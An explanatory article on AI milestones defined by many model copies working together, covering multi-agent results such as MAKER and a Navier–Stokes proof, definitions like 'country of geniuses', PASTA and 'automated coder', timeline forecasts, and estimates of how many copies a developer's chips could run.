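# AI milestones reached by many copies working together

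## What does it mean for many copies to reach a milestone together?

An AI milestone is a stated level of ability, such as passing a professional exam or doing a week of a programmer's work unaided, that forecasters, companies and governments use to track progress. Most milestones describe one system working on one task, but some describe what many copies of a system can do together. The best known of these is the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" described by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Such milestones make sense because a trained AI model is a file of numbers. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run it once or ten thousand times, and every run starts with everything the model learned in training.

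A group of copies can pass a test that one copy fails. One example is the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, so twenty disks need 1,048,575. Leading language models working alone could write out the moves for five or six disks, but almost never for more. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that solved the twenty-disk puzzle without a mistake using gpt-4.1-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model. Each call to the model received a general strategy and the current position of the disks, and returned a single move and the new position. For every move, the system collected answers until one led all the others by three votes. It discarded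 answers that were too long or badly formatted, since those contained more errors.

The arithmetic shows how much the voting matters. If each answer is right with probability p, the task has s steps, and an answer needs a lead of k votes over a single wrong rival, the chance of a perfect run is

P = [1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k]^(−s)

If p is 99.9%, roughly what Meyerson and colleagues measured for answers of normal length, the chance of completing the twenty-disk puzzle is effectively zero with k = 1, which means accepting the first answer. It rises to about 35% with k = 2 and about 99.9% with k = 3. The formula assumes that errors are independent, and they mostly were, though one move took 18 rounds.

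Whether gpt-4.1-mini can solve the twenty-disk puzzle depends on what the question allows. The prompt supplied the strategy, so the experiment tested execution rather than insight, and the calls had no tools. A single copy allowed to write a program could plausibly have solved the puzzle in a few lines of code. More ordinary tests raise the same problem. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gives two scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web: 83.73% for a single agent and 86.57% for several. A forecast that the model would pass 85% is true only on the second score. A forecast about what one user gets from one session should use the single agent's score. A forecast about what a well-funded developer could do with the model should use the group's score, together with what the group cost to run. Either is reasonable to forecast, but the forecaster has to choose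 beforehand.

### Models, instances, agents and collectives

Strictly, a model is the trained file, whose numbers are its weights. An instance, or copy, is one running session of the model with its own context, meaning the instructions, documents and earlier output available to it. An agent is an instance that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and takes a series of actions towards a goal. Each of MAKER's calls makes one move without tools and then ends, so the calls are instances but not agents, although their designers call them "microagents".

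A collective is a set of instances that someone has put to work on a common goal, whether or not they exchange messages. A collective milestone is a threshold defined by what the collective does.

Copies with identical weights can still do different jobs. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes a mid-sized model trained to work as a small company. One instance acts as chief executive and hires up to eight others under titles such as "Quantitative Analyst" or "Data Engineer". All of them run on the same weights, and only their contexts differ. Other collectives mix models. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a research assistant in which one model, Claude Opus 4, directs agents running on another, Claude Sonnet 4, so the system's score can't be credited to either model alone.

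### Three ways of using copies

The simplest way for many copies to reach a milestone together is to let several try the same task separately and then select one answer. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) lists Grok 4 Heavy and o3-pro as examples. The method depends on the selector, which may be a vote, an automatic test or another instance. It works well when a right answer is easier to recognize than to find. On their own version of BrowseComp, Zarov and colleagues got 19.3% from one agent, 28.0% from the nine-member company and 35.8% from eight separate attempts with a selector.

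Copies can also divide a task and work on their parts without messaging one another, like a family splitting a shopping list at the supermarket. This works if the task is split well. Anthropic's research system worked this way in 2025. A lead agent divided the question into parts, sent each to a subagent with written instructions, and waited for the reports. Subagents could not contact one another, and the lead could not redirect them halfway, so bad splits wasted effort. On a question about the semiconductor shortage, one subagent studied the car industry's chip crisis of 2021 while two others did the same work on current supply chains.

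The third way is an organization whose members communicate as they work, as in a restaurant kitchen, where the other cooks hold back their dishes if the grill is running late. Zarov and colleagues describe a company of agents that post to shared channels, send direct messages, file documents in an archive and can read each other's full working record. Communication helps most when the parts of a task depend on each other. Epoch AI gives the example of programming, where agents editing the same code can undo each other's changes. On JobBench, a test of professional work, the company scored 37.0%, compared with 25.2% for eight separate attempts. The drawback is coordination cost, the effort that goes into messages, waiting and merging instead of into the task.

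Real systems often combine these. MAKER divides the puzzle move by move and then uses independent attempts within each move.

### Three kinds of gain

People who say that many copies are "more capable" than one may mean that the group finishes a given task sooner. They may mean that it does more tasks at once, as when a hundred copies answer a hundred emails, though each reply is no better and takes no less time to write than if one copy were working alone. Or they may mean that the group solves a task that one copy would never solve, however long it ran.

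The last claim is by far the hardest to establish, because a single copy that fails may only have run out of time or budget. Anthropic's engineers asked for the names of all board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. Their group of agents found them, but a single agent, searching slowly, one step at a time, did not. The difference may be due to how many tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) each used. The engineers found that token use explained 80% of the variation in BrowseComp scores, and that groups used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, while single agents used about 4 times as many. Nobody reported how the single agent would have done with the group's token budget.

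Zarov and colleagues compared a company of agents with a single agent that wrote as many tokens. On IMO-ProofBench-Advanced, a set of olympiad-style proofs, their model scored 23.8% alone and 39.0% as a company with eight hires. When they made a single agent keep working until it had written as many tokens as the company, it scored 38.8%, so almost all of the improvement came from doing more work. The company was faster, though, taking an estimated 48 minutes per problem against 132 for the longer-working agent. Across the eleven tests where the company beat the ordinary single agent, the longer-working agent recovered about four fifths of the gain. These are the developers' own tests of one model well below the frontier, so the fraction may not carry over to stronger models. They do show that a gain in speed can easily be mistaken for a gain in ability when the single agent gets a smaller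 token budget.

MAKER is a better candidate for the third kind of gain, because each added move gives a lone instance another chance to fail. Meyerson and colleagues use "multi-agent advantage" to mean a solution that no single-agent system could reach. Applying this to every possible single agent would be an overstatement, because tools were banned. The copies also did not need to run simultaneously. The same calls made one after another would have produced the same solution, only later, so the gain came from fresh contexts and repeated votes.

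The distinction goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes three forms that an intellect far beyond the human level might take. As the reading guide *Superintelligence 5* summarizes them, a speed superintelligence does what a human does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, is especially good at work that splits into parallel parts, and improves with more members or better organization. A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot.

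Bostrom's forms are kinds of system, while the three gains are kinds of result, and they match only loosely. A group can finish a divisible job sooner even if no member thinks faster, whereas a faster mind also speeds up a job that cannot be divided. To qualify as Bostrom's collective form, a group must vastly outperform every existing cognitive system, including companies and whole scientific communities, across many general fields. That is much harder than beating one human expert or one copy of the same model.

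### What a collective milestone must specify

Nobody can test a phrase like "a country of geniuses" until someone specifies the number of copies, their speed, the compute budget, the time allowed, the human help and the required output. A recent result shows how these details can be filled in. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that a group of agents had settled a famous open question about the equations of fluid motion. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) adds what executives told reporters about the cost.

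| Detail | What it has to settle | The Navier–Stokes run |
|---|---|---|
| Number of copies | How many run at once, and how many over the whole effort | On the order of 10,000 at once in the successful group; OpenAI gives no overall total |
| Speed | How fast each copy works | OpenAI gives no figure; roughly 40 output tokens per second per agent, if 10,000 agents ran throughout and wrote all the output (arithmetic) |
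| Compute budget | Total computation or money | About 130 billion output tokens; "millions of dollars", according to Axios |
| Time allowed | Wall-clock time from start to finish | About 88 hours to the proof, then 17 more for a version that a computer can check |
| Human help | What people may contribute before and during the run | Staff chose the problem, assigned versions of it to different groups, moved agents over from other problems and passed findings between groups |
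| Required output | What counts as success, and who or what checks it | A proof that an initially smooth flow can break down, with a formal version in the proof language Lean |

Changing one entry can change the claim entirely. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours put in 880,000 agent-hours, and a hundred agents would put in nearly as many in a year. Whether the two efforts are interchangeable depends on how much returns diminish as agents are added and on whether a year is an acceptable wait.

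Descriptions of a group milestone can easily leave out human help. OpenAI's staff intervened during the agents' 88 hours of work. About 100 agents first solved a related problem, the breakdown of a fluid without viscosity, in about 50 hours. Staff then gave that solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes, used the company's coding tool Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group, and switched the agents to a newer version of the model partway through. A milestone would be considerably harder to reach if the group had to choose its own problems and recover from its own dead ends.

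### Two boundary cases

Some products start helper agents without the user having to set them up. GPT‑5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI released in July 2026, has a setting named "ultra" that by default coordinates four agents in parallel. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* describes it as going "beyond the capabilities of a single agent". In OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), ultra scores modestly higher than the ordinary setting, rising from 88.8% to 91.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work), from 90.4% to 92.2% on BrowseComp, and from 71.2% to 74.3% on SEC-Bench Pro (software security). OpenAI acknowledges that ultra uses more tokens, so these scores don't compare the two settings at equal token use.

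Ultra is a collective in the sense used here, even though the user sees a single product, because several instances, each with its own context, work towards one goal, the user's task. Seeing only one product does make scoring mistakes more likely. OpenAI credits "GPT‑5.6 Sol" with 92.2% on BrowseComp in the running text of its July announcement, but the tables list that score under Sol Ultra and give Sol 90.4%. A forecaster who read only the text would record a group's result as a single agent's.

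The other case is the growing population of agents belonging to different firms and people, which trade, negotiate and exchange information with no common goal. An expert-insights paper from the American research institute RAND describes this population as a distributed superintelligence that already exists, because models and agents together achieve what no single model can. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) similarly hold, in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, that intelligence has always been a property of groups. They expect the next leap to come from billions of humans and AI agents interacting, much as earlier leaps came from language, writing and institutions.

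Such a population is not a collective in the sense used here, because nobody has put its members to work on a common goal. Most of the six details therefore can't be specified. There is no required output, budget or finishing time, so there is no test that the population could pass or fail. It may well matter anyway, as Evans and colleagues argue, and a market can certainly produce things that none of its members planned. Part of the population may also qualify as a collective. Evans and colleagues describe an agent that meets a hard problem, starts copies of itself, gives them subtasks and recombines the results. That agent and its copies form a collective even if everything around them does not.

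## Which milestones are defined by many copies working together?

Some milestones associated with many copies specify a workforce, including how good each copy is, how many there are and how fast they work. Others specify a job, such as writing all of a laboratory's code, regardless of whether one copy does it or a million. A developer could assemble the specified workforce and still not get the job done, or could get the job done with a very different workforce.

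### A country of geniuses

Amodei's phrase summarizes a longer definition from *Machines of Loving Grace*, his October 2024 essay about the good that AI might do. The essay lists six properties of what he calls "powerful AI".

Four of the six concern a single copy. It must be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Amodei's examples are proving unsolved theorems, writing extremely good novels and building difficult software from scratch. It must have every interface a remote worker has, including video, a mouse and keyboard and the internet, and use them more skilfully than the most capable humans. It must carry out tasks that take hours, days or weeks on its own, asking for clarification as a good employee would. It has no body, but it can operate tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.

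The last two properties distinguish a country of geniuses from a single one. The computing resources used to train the model must be enough to run millions of copies, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies must also be able to work separately on unrelated tasks or, if needed, all together as human colleagues would, perhaps with some trained further for particular jobs. Speed is a property of each copy, but it matters here because the total amount of work depends on the number of copies multiplied by their speed. At ten times human speed, a million copies would get through as many hours of work as 10 million people, and at a hundred times human speed, as many as 100 million people. Amodei expected the computing clusters of about 2027 to be large enough to run this many copies.

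The condition on numbers is about capacity, so a developer with enough capacity would satisfy it even if it used nearly all its chips to serve customers and never had more than a few hundred copies work together on anything. The condition on cooperation is also looser than it sounds. Millions of humans collaborate through firms, markets and journals rather than as one team, so copies that cooperated in the same way would presumably qualify.

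The definition doesn't specify what the country has to produce, because Amodei thinks the answer varies by field. He rejects both the idea that such a population would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little. More geniuses help little where something else limits progress, just as more pilots help little in an air force that has run out of planes. Cell cultures grow no faster when more researchers are waiting for them, and particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them. He is much more hopeful about tools such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He guesses that many more talented researchers could make discoveries of that kind at least ten times as often, partly because most of these discoveries can be pursued independently and in parallel.

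Amodei also allows that the "AI model" in his definition might involve several interacting models, so a team of copies could count as one genius. The conditions on a single copy would then apply to a small group instead. For example, a developer could naturally count the four agents in GPT‑5.6 Sol's "ultra" setting as one model.

Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), repeats the six properties unchanged, then asks the reader to imagine a literal country of geniuses appearing somewhere in about 2027. Its 50 million inhabitants would all be much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist, and the country could take ten cognitive actions for every one the rest of the world could take.

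The image puts "millions" at 50 million, but Amodei doesn't say whether these are copies or human-equivalents (the number of human workers whose output the copies would match). If they are copies and each works ten times as fast as a person, they do the work of 500 million people. If they are human-equivalents, they represent the work of 50 million people, which 5 million copies could do at that speed. He also justifies the ten-to-one advantage by saying that AI systems can run hundreds of times faster than humans, which is above the range in his own definition.

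The image of a country adds the question of what the group wants. The six properties enable the copies to cooperate but don't include shared goals. In the 2026 essay, Amodei puts the reader in the place of a national security adviser who has to ask whether the country is hostile, who controls it and whether it could dominate the world. He imagines its population dividing its efforts among software, cyber operations, physical technology, relationship building and statecraft. This is a useful way to think about danger, and equally so with 20 million inhabitants or 50 million, but it doesn't provide a new test for whether the country exists.

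### The work of an organization

In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had drawn up a five-level scale to track its progress. The first four levels are chatbots, which hold conversations; "reasoners", which solve problems at a human level; agents, which take actions; and "innovators", which help with invention. The highest level is "organizations", AI that can do the work of an organization.

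The fifth level describes a job that usually takes many people, but it doesn't require any number of copies. It also doesn't specify which kind of organization the AI must be able to replace. Decades of progress could separate an AI that can do the office work of a plumbing firm from one that can do the work of a company that designs computer chips. A forecaster would have to add the organization's size and field, how long the AI must keep it going, and which decisions people may still make.

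Looking like an organization is certainly not enough. Zarov and colleagues built a company of agents with a chief executive, but it scored well below 50% on professional work. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes group is a stronger candidate, because any mathematics institute would be proud of its result. But OpenAI's staff directed the effort, which is management's job in a human institute. An AI doing all of an institute's work would have to do that too.

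On a demanding reading, the top level of OpenAI's scale may describe superintelligence, since no individual human can do what a large company does, but OpenAI's phrase also covers less capable systems. An AI that only matched one ordinary organization would fit the phrase and still fall well short of Bostrom's collective superintelligence. An AI that could take over the work of any organization, faster and at lower cost, might reach it.

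### PASTA: a process instead of a system

In 2021, Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, proposed a milestone that does not refer to a workforce. He wanted to forecast when AI might change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and he thought arguments about "artificial general intelligence" raised unnecessary issues. *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* instead describes a Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement, or PASTA, which is AI that can essentially automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. PASTA may be a single system or a collection of systems.

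Karnofsky sketches how a collection of AIs might come about. Developers train some AIs to write papers, others to design or criticize blueprints and manufacturing processes, and "manager" AIs to hand out the work. They also train "judge" AIs to recognize whether a paper contains an original idea or an error, then use the judges to train AIs that write better papers. He thinks this is more likely to happen through separate products, each earning its own revenue, than through one deliberate project. The products would spread to more and more tasks until some set of them could do everything in research that used to need a person.

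On this view, PASTA could exist before anyone noticed. One company might have the manager and another the judge, with nobody yet using them together. The definition is ambiguous about whether such an unassembled set counts. The words "can do" suggest that it does, but nobody could know that the parts would work together without trying them.

Copies matter more to the consequences of PASTA than to whether it has been achieved. Karnofsky points out that such systems could copy themselves, sometimes only temporarily, and run at different speeds. If their research made it cheaper to run more of them, the additional systems would produce more ideas, and income from those ideas would fund still more systems. Human researchers can't multiply in this way, which is why he regards the supply of minds as the present bottleneck. But he sets no minimum number, speed or cost. A collection of systems that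 did all of science at ten times the price of human scientists would meet the definition as written, but would be too expensive to start this feedback loop.

The hardest word in the definition is "all". In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky later called full automation the weakest point of his larger argument, because AI might automate only 99% of what science and technology need. If people still have to do steps that used to take 1% of a project's time, and the rest of the work has to wait for them, the project can never run more than 100 times faster, no matter how many copies do the rest. If those steps took 10% of the time, the limit is ten times faster. That may still be a dramatic change, but it is a different forecast from one with no such limit.

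### Superhuman and automated coders

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, gives far more precise definitions. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines a "superhuman coder" by what an AI company could do with 5% of its compute. The company must be able to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, and each agent must, on average, finish the coding tasks of AI research 30 times faster than the company's best engineer does.

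Speed is measured by how quickly tasks are finished, so an agent that typed at only ten times human speed but made fewer false starts could qualify. The agents must also be able to do tasks from any human researcher's area of expertise. The definition doesn't require them to decide which experiments are worth running, though Lifland and Jurkovic expected the first superhuman coder to be at least as good at this as the median researcher at a leading company.

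To meet the definition, a company with 200 research engineers would need to be able to run 6,000 agents on a twentieth of its compute, with each agent finishing in one working day what takes the best engineer six weeks. If the agents' work simply added up, they would match 180,000 copies of that engineer. It may not add up, but the definition doesn't require it to.

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* introduced an easier headline milestone, the "automated coder", an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. An AI qualifies if a present-day company could replace all its human coders with the AI and its work would go as fast as with human coders and no AI. The company may again use 5% of its compute to run the AI, but the definition no longer specifies the number of agents or how fast each one works.

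The comparison is between AI without human coders and human coders without AI. Suppose that each alone would produce 100 units of useful code a month, and the two together 150. The company then has an automated coder, even though dismissing its human coders would reduce its output by a third. In its update for the second quarter of 2026, the AI Futures Project expresses the same idea as a choice in which the leading company would rather fire its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

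The same model uses two further milestones. One is the "superhuman AI researcher", which can do all of a company's AI research on software. It must qualify as an automated coder and also have "research taste", the skill of choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results. Its research taste must match that of a company whose researchers were all as good as its best one. The compute limit for research taste is 1%, lower than for coding because companies currently spend less human labour on choosing experiments than on writing code.

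The AI Futures Project also defines a milestone beyond research, "top-human-expert-dominating AI", or TED-AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This definition separates ability from capacity more clearly than Amodei does. Given three months and the resources of a large technology company, TED-AI could automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States. It doesn't have to do all of them at once, since there may not be enough chips, but it must be able to do any tenth of them with half of the country's AI-relevant compute.

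The table sets these definitions side by side. "None" means that the definition leaves the matter open.

| Milestone | Condition on one copy | Condition on the group | Output required | Could it be checked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI | Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields; works alone for up to weeks; uses everything a remote worker uses | Training resources can run millions of copies at 10–100 times human speed, working separately or together | None | Skill and numbers, yes; cooperation among millions only by trying it |
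| OpenAI's fifth level | None | None | The work of an organization | Only once someone names the organization and the standard |
| PASTA | None | None; may be one system or many | All human activities needed to speed up science and technology | With difficulty, because a single overlooked activity would be enough to refute the claim |
| Superhuman coder | Finishes AI research coding tasks 30 times faster than the best engineer, on average | 30 times as many agents as human research engineers, on 5% of compute | None for the group as a whole | Largely, by the company itself or by someone with access to its records |
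| Automated coder | None | Runs on 5% of compute | Coding as productive as that of human coders without AI | In principle, by removing the human coders; otherwise by estimate |
| Superhuman AI researcher | None beyond the skills needed for the output | 5% of compute for coding, 1% for research taste | All AI software research, with taste at the level of the best researcher | Less easily, because good taste may take months to show |
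| TED-AI | At least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Can do any tenth of the jobs with half of US AI compute | Able to automate 95% of US remote jobs | By testing a sample of jobs |

### Three hard cases

A million copies could each be as skilled and as fast as Amodei requires, yet spoil any project that two of them share, because one overwrites the other's files or each waits for the other to begin. This population would not be powerful AI, because it would fail half of the last condition. It could still take on a million separate tasks, each of which would take an expert weeks, so most of the reasons for caring about Amodei's threshold would apply before anyone had crossed it.

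The same population could be a superhuman coder under the 2025 definition, if the company has few enough engineers and can run the agents on 5% of its compute. The definition covers the number of agents, their speed and the compute they use, and coding tasks can be handed out separately. But the milestone is slightly different in the December 2025 model, where the AI must be as productive as a company with 30 copies of every coder, each as good as the best coder and 30 times faster. Because human coders cooperate, a million agents working separately would fall short of that company wherever pieces of code have to fit together.

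Copies that work separately might still pass as an automated coder if one fast copy could handle each large piece of software. They would not be PASTA if people had to combine their findings, because PASTA automates that step too. OpenAI's fifth level requires AI to do the work of an organization. Separate copies could do the work of a translation agency, where each translator has a separate document, but could hardly do the work of a car maker.

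Next, suppose that a thousand copies together match a leading AI laboratory. Each copy alone is about as useful as a middling junior employee and works at human speed, but together they choose experiments, write the code and make discoveries as fast as the laboratory's staff. MAKER showed that good organization can help weak copies achieve much more, though this group would have to find its own strategy.

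OpenAI's fifth level best fits an organization of that kind. If the group does its coding with no more than 5% of the laboratory's compute, it is also an automated coder. It qualifies as a superhuman AI researcher only if its research taste matches that of a staff made up entirely of top researchers, a higher standard than matching an ordinary laboratory. To qualify as PASTA, it would have to do the same in medicine, materials and every other field, though its individual members could be weak.

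This group of a thousand copies is not a superhuman coder, because no agent in it works 30 times faster than the best engineer. It is not powerful AI either, because its members are not geniuses. Amodei's loophole might allow the whole group to count as one genius if it were good enough at most fields, but a country of geniuses would then need millions of such groups, or billions of copies. A forecaster waiting for that country could therefore miss the automation of a laboratory.

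The last case is a single copy fast enough to do in a day what a department of 200 people does in a day, with no colleagues to coordinate with. If the department is a company's whole coding staff and the copy uses less than 5% of the compute, it is an automated coder, so that milestone isn't strictly a collective one. In practice a company would probably run many agents, but the test is how much coding they get done and how much compute they use.

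A single copy that did the coding of 200 engineers would fall far short of the superhuman coder milestone. To meet it, the company would need 6,000 agents, whose combined work could be worth that of 180,000 top engineers. The copy would count as a country of geniuses only if the resources used to train it could run millions more like it. It would meet OpenAI's fifth level if "an organization" can be as small as 200 people and the copy did all the organization's work, including deciding what to work on. The definition of PASTA allows a single system, so the copy would fail it only because a department of 200 engineers covers a small part of science.

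If a milestone specifies a number of copies to indicate a total amount of work, it can exclude a single system that does that work faster.

### How near are these milestones?

Karnofsky argued in 2021 that PASTA was more likely than not this century. Amodei's dates are much closer. In October 2024 he thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026, while allowing that it could take much longer. In January 2026 he saw a decent chance of it within one to two years and a very strong chance within the next few. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, calls the country of geniuses likely if scaling laws continue for "only a year or two longer". (Scaling laws are the regular improvement of models as developers add computing power and data.)

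On all three occasions the early date was a year or two away. "As early as 2026" was never his central estimate, so this is not quite a failed prediction, but it is a reason to treat the early dates with some caution. His evidence is also mainly about the ability of a single copy. He points to progress on unsolved mathematical problems, strong engineers who hand nearly all their coding to AI, and gains in biology, finance and physics. None of this shows whether millions of copies could cooperate as well as people do. He comes closest to a collective milestone when he writes that the current generation of AI might be only one to two years from building the next one autonomously.

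The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts in both directions. In April 2025, Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030 and Jurkovic's was 2028. The December 2025 model put it at about 2032, mainly because the forecasters now expected AI to help less on the way to full automation of coding. In the second-quarter update of 2026, they thought the automated coder, an easier milestone, had not yet arrived but might be close. They judged events to be moving at 70–90% of the speed of the *AI 2027* scenario; at 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

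Their preferred method now uses coding uplift, the number of times faster that software engineers at AI companies work because of AI. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the simplest version of the method assumes that the excess over 1 doubles at a steady rate. If uplift is now u, the automated coder corresponds to an uplift of U, and the excess doubles every T months, the wait in months is

T × log₂[(U − 1)/(u − 1)]

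Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, sets u at 2, U at 20 and T at 5 months, giving a wait of about 21 months. The starting value, u, is uncertain. A survey of Anthropic's own employees in April 2026 gave an average of 4, which would shorten the wait to about 13 months, but the forecasters suspect that those employees overestimate the help they get. An experiment by METR, a research organization that measures the abilities of AI agents, found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought these figures were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Starting from 1.2 would lengthen the wait to about 33 months.

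The earlier method extrapolated an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objects that a single assumption, about whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, could move the earlier method's forecast for an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The AI Futures Project has since given the most weight to uplift, for which the required threshold is less uncertain. It also tried extrapolating the leading AI company's revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but the same few people chose the inputs to all three, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favored the answer they already believed.

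Their forecasts also assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. Even on that assumption, Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, puts the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 at 60%, below the model's 70%. One of his worries is that the AI's judgment and reliability may improve more slowly than its narrow technical skill. Uplift might not reveal that problem for a while, because engineers who work alongside AI can catch its mistakes, whereas an automated coder would have to work without those engineers.

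## How many copies could one developer run?

A large AI developer can probably run millions of copies of its best model at once, because the chips used to train the model can run it after training ends. Training takes more computation than running a copy because the model learns from trillions of tokens, and each token takes about three times as many operations in training as in ordinary use. The extra operations calculate how to adjust the model's weights.

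Suppose a developer trains a model on 30 trillion tokens in three months. Its chips have to process nearly 4 million tokens every second. If the same chips were equally busy running the finished model, they could process nearly 12 million tokens a second, enough for more than a million copies each writing ten tokens a second.

### From chips to copies

The number of copies can be estimated more directly from the chips and the size of the model:

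copies = (chips × operations per second × utilization) / (2 × active parameters × tokens per second per copy)

The top line is the number of operations the chips actually carry out each second. Utilization is the fraction of their theoretical maximum that they achieve, which is usually low because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. The bottom line is the number of operations one copy needs each second. Active parameters are the weights the model uses for each token, and each takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition.

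For example, a developer might have 100,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations per second. At 10% utilization, they would carry out 10^19 operations per second in total. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs 2 × 10^11 operations per token, so the chips would produce 50 million tokens per second. That is enough for 5 million copies at 10 tokens per second each, or 500,000 copies at 100.

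The first case has 50 copies per chip, which is possible because a group of chips can hold one set of weights and use it to write the next token for many copies at once. To write more tokens per second for each copy, the chips usually have to serve fewer copies at a time, which lowers utilization. The figure of 500,000 is therefore optimistic if the 10% utilization is for slow copies.

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (October 2025) estimates that people think at about 380 words a minute. That is 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, or about 8 tokens per second. A copy running at 100 tokens per second is about twelve times as fast, although it may need more tokens than a person to do the same task.

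### OpenAI's chips

The same calculation works for a real company, with rougher inputs. Epoch AI used press reports to estimate that OpenAI had computing power equal to 1.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and that about 44% of it, or 480,000 H100s, was running models for users. With utilization between 5% and 30%, those chips could do about 10^25 operations a day, or 1.2 × 10^20 per second.

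OpenAI hasn't published the size of GPT-5, its leading model at the time. Epoch AI guessed that it had between 50 billion and 300 billion active parameters, so each token would take between 100 billion and 600 billion operations. Dividing the available operations per second by those figures gives between 190 million and 1.2 billion tokens per second. If each copy produced 10 tokens per second, that would be enough for between 19 million and 120 million copies.

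Epoch AI checked this against usage of OpenAI's models. ChatGPT was probably sending around 4 billion messages a day. If these averaged 4,000 tokens, and software developers' use of the models added a quarter to the total, GPT-5 was writing about 20 trillion tokens a day. Combining the two methods gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day, or 220 million per second. That would support 22 million copies at 10 tokens per second or 2.2 million at 100. A 2025 fleet therefore already came close to the numbers in Amodei's definition of powerful AI, at least at the lower end of his range of speeds.

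The count should be higher by late 2026. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, estimates that the computing power available for running models grows very roughly 2.5-fold a year. If OpenAI's fleet grew at that rate, it would reach the equivalent of 1.2 million H100s by autumn 2026, enough to run 55 million copies of GPT-5 at 10 tokens per second. This is an extrapolation, and OpenAI's newer models may need more computation per token than GPT-5 did.

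Even the 2025 capacity far exceeds what any known collective has used. The 10,000 agents in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes group together wrote about 410,000 tokens per second. If their model needed no more computation per token than GPT-5, they would have used about 0.2% of that capacity.

### What the formula leaves out

Memory may be the most important factor that the illustration above leaves out. The chips must store the results of processing each copy's context, and these take up more memory as the context grows. In the illustration, 50 copies shared each chip. If a chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, each copy gets at most 1.6 gigabytes, even with no room set aside for the weights. An agent that has been working for hours on a large body of code could easily need more. If each copy needed 10 gigabytes, at most eight would fit on a chip, and the total would fall from 5 million copies to at most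 800,000.

Long contexts also slow down the copies that do fit, because the chips have to read the stored results again for every new token. Epoch AI notes that memory speed, rather than calculation speed, typically limits this kind of work, but it accounts for this in its estimate only through the low utilization figure. A better estimate would include the developer's total memory speed as well as its operations per second.

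The formula also counts tokens, and an agent may write thousands of them before each action, so a copy that writes twelve times faster than a person thinks can still take longer to finish a task. A copy that reasons for 5,000 tokens before each action, at 10 tokens per second, acts about once every eight minutes. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. At 100 tokens per second, writing that many takes between 17 minutes and nearly three hours, not counting time spent waiting for programs to run.

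A developer also needs its chips for other work. Epoch AI estimates that more than half of OpenAI's computing power went to training and experiments. A developer could pause these for a while but would be unlikely to give them up for long, because AI research depends on running experiments, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Most of the remaining computing power served customers, and diverting it would reduce revenue. A million copies at 10 tokens per second write 864 billion tokens a day. At $10 per million tokens, the price that Epoch AI uses for GPT-5, a developer that could have sold those tokens would lose $8.6 million a day, or about $3 billion a year.

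A developer might well decide that this was worthwhile, but some of the milestones would require far less. On Epoch AI's figures, the 5% of compute allowed for a superhuman coder would give OpenAI about 25 million tokens per second. Shared among 6,000 agents, that is more than 4,000 tokens per second each, much more than an ordinary copy can write. A company with that much compute could easily run enough copies, but its model might not be good enough.

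### Published estimates of the workforce

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI could deploy about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. For comparison, the world's largest employer has 2.1 million staff. The estimate covers only tasks AI could already do, so it doesn't mean OpenAI could have replaced 7 million people.

The interval is wide partly because it is unclear how many tokens make up a day's work. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by the 240,000 that a person thinks in a day gives 80 million workers. But GPT-5's record on software tasks suggests that it needs between 800,000 and 8 million tokens to do what a person does in eight hours, which gives between 2.4 million and 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two approaches because neither is right for every job. For example, GPT-5 can translate a document using far fewer tokens than a human translator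 would think, but it uses many more than a human programmer would to debug a program.

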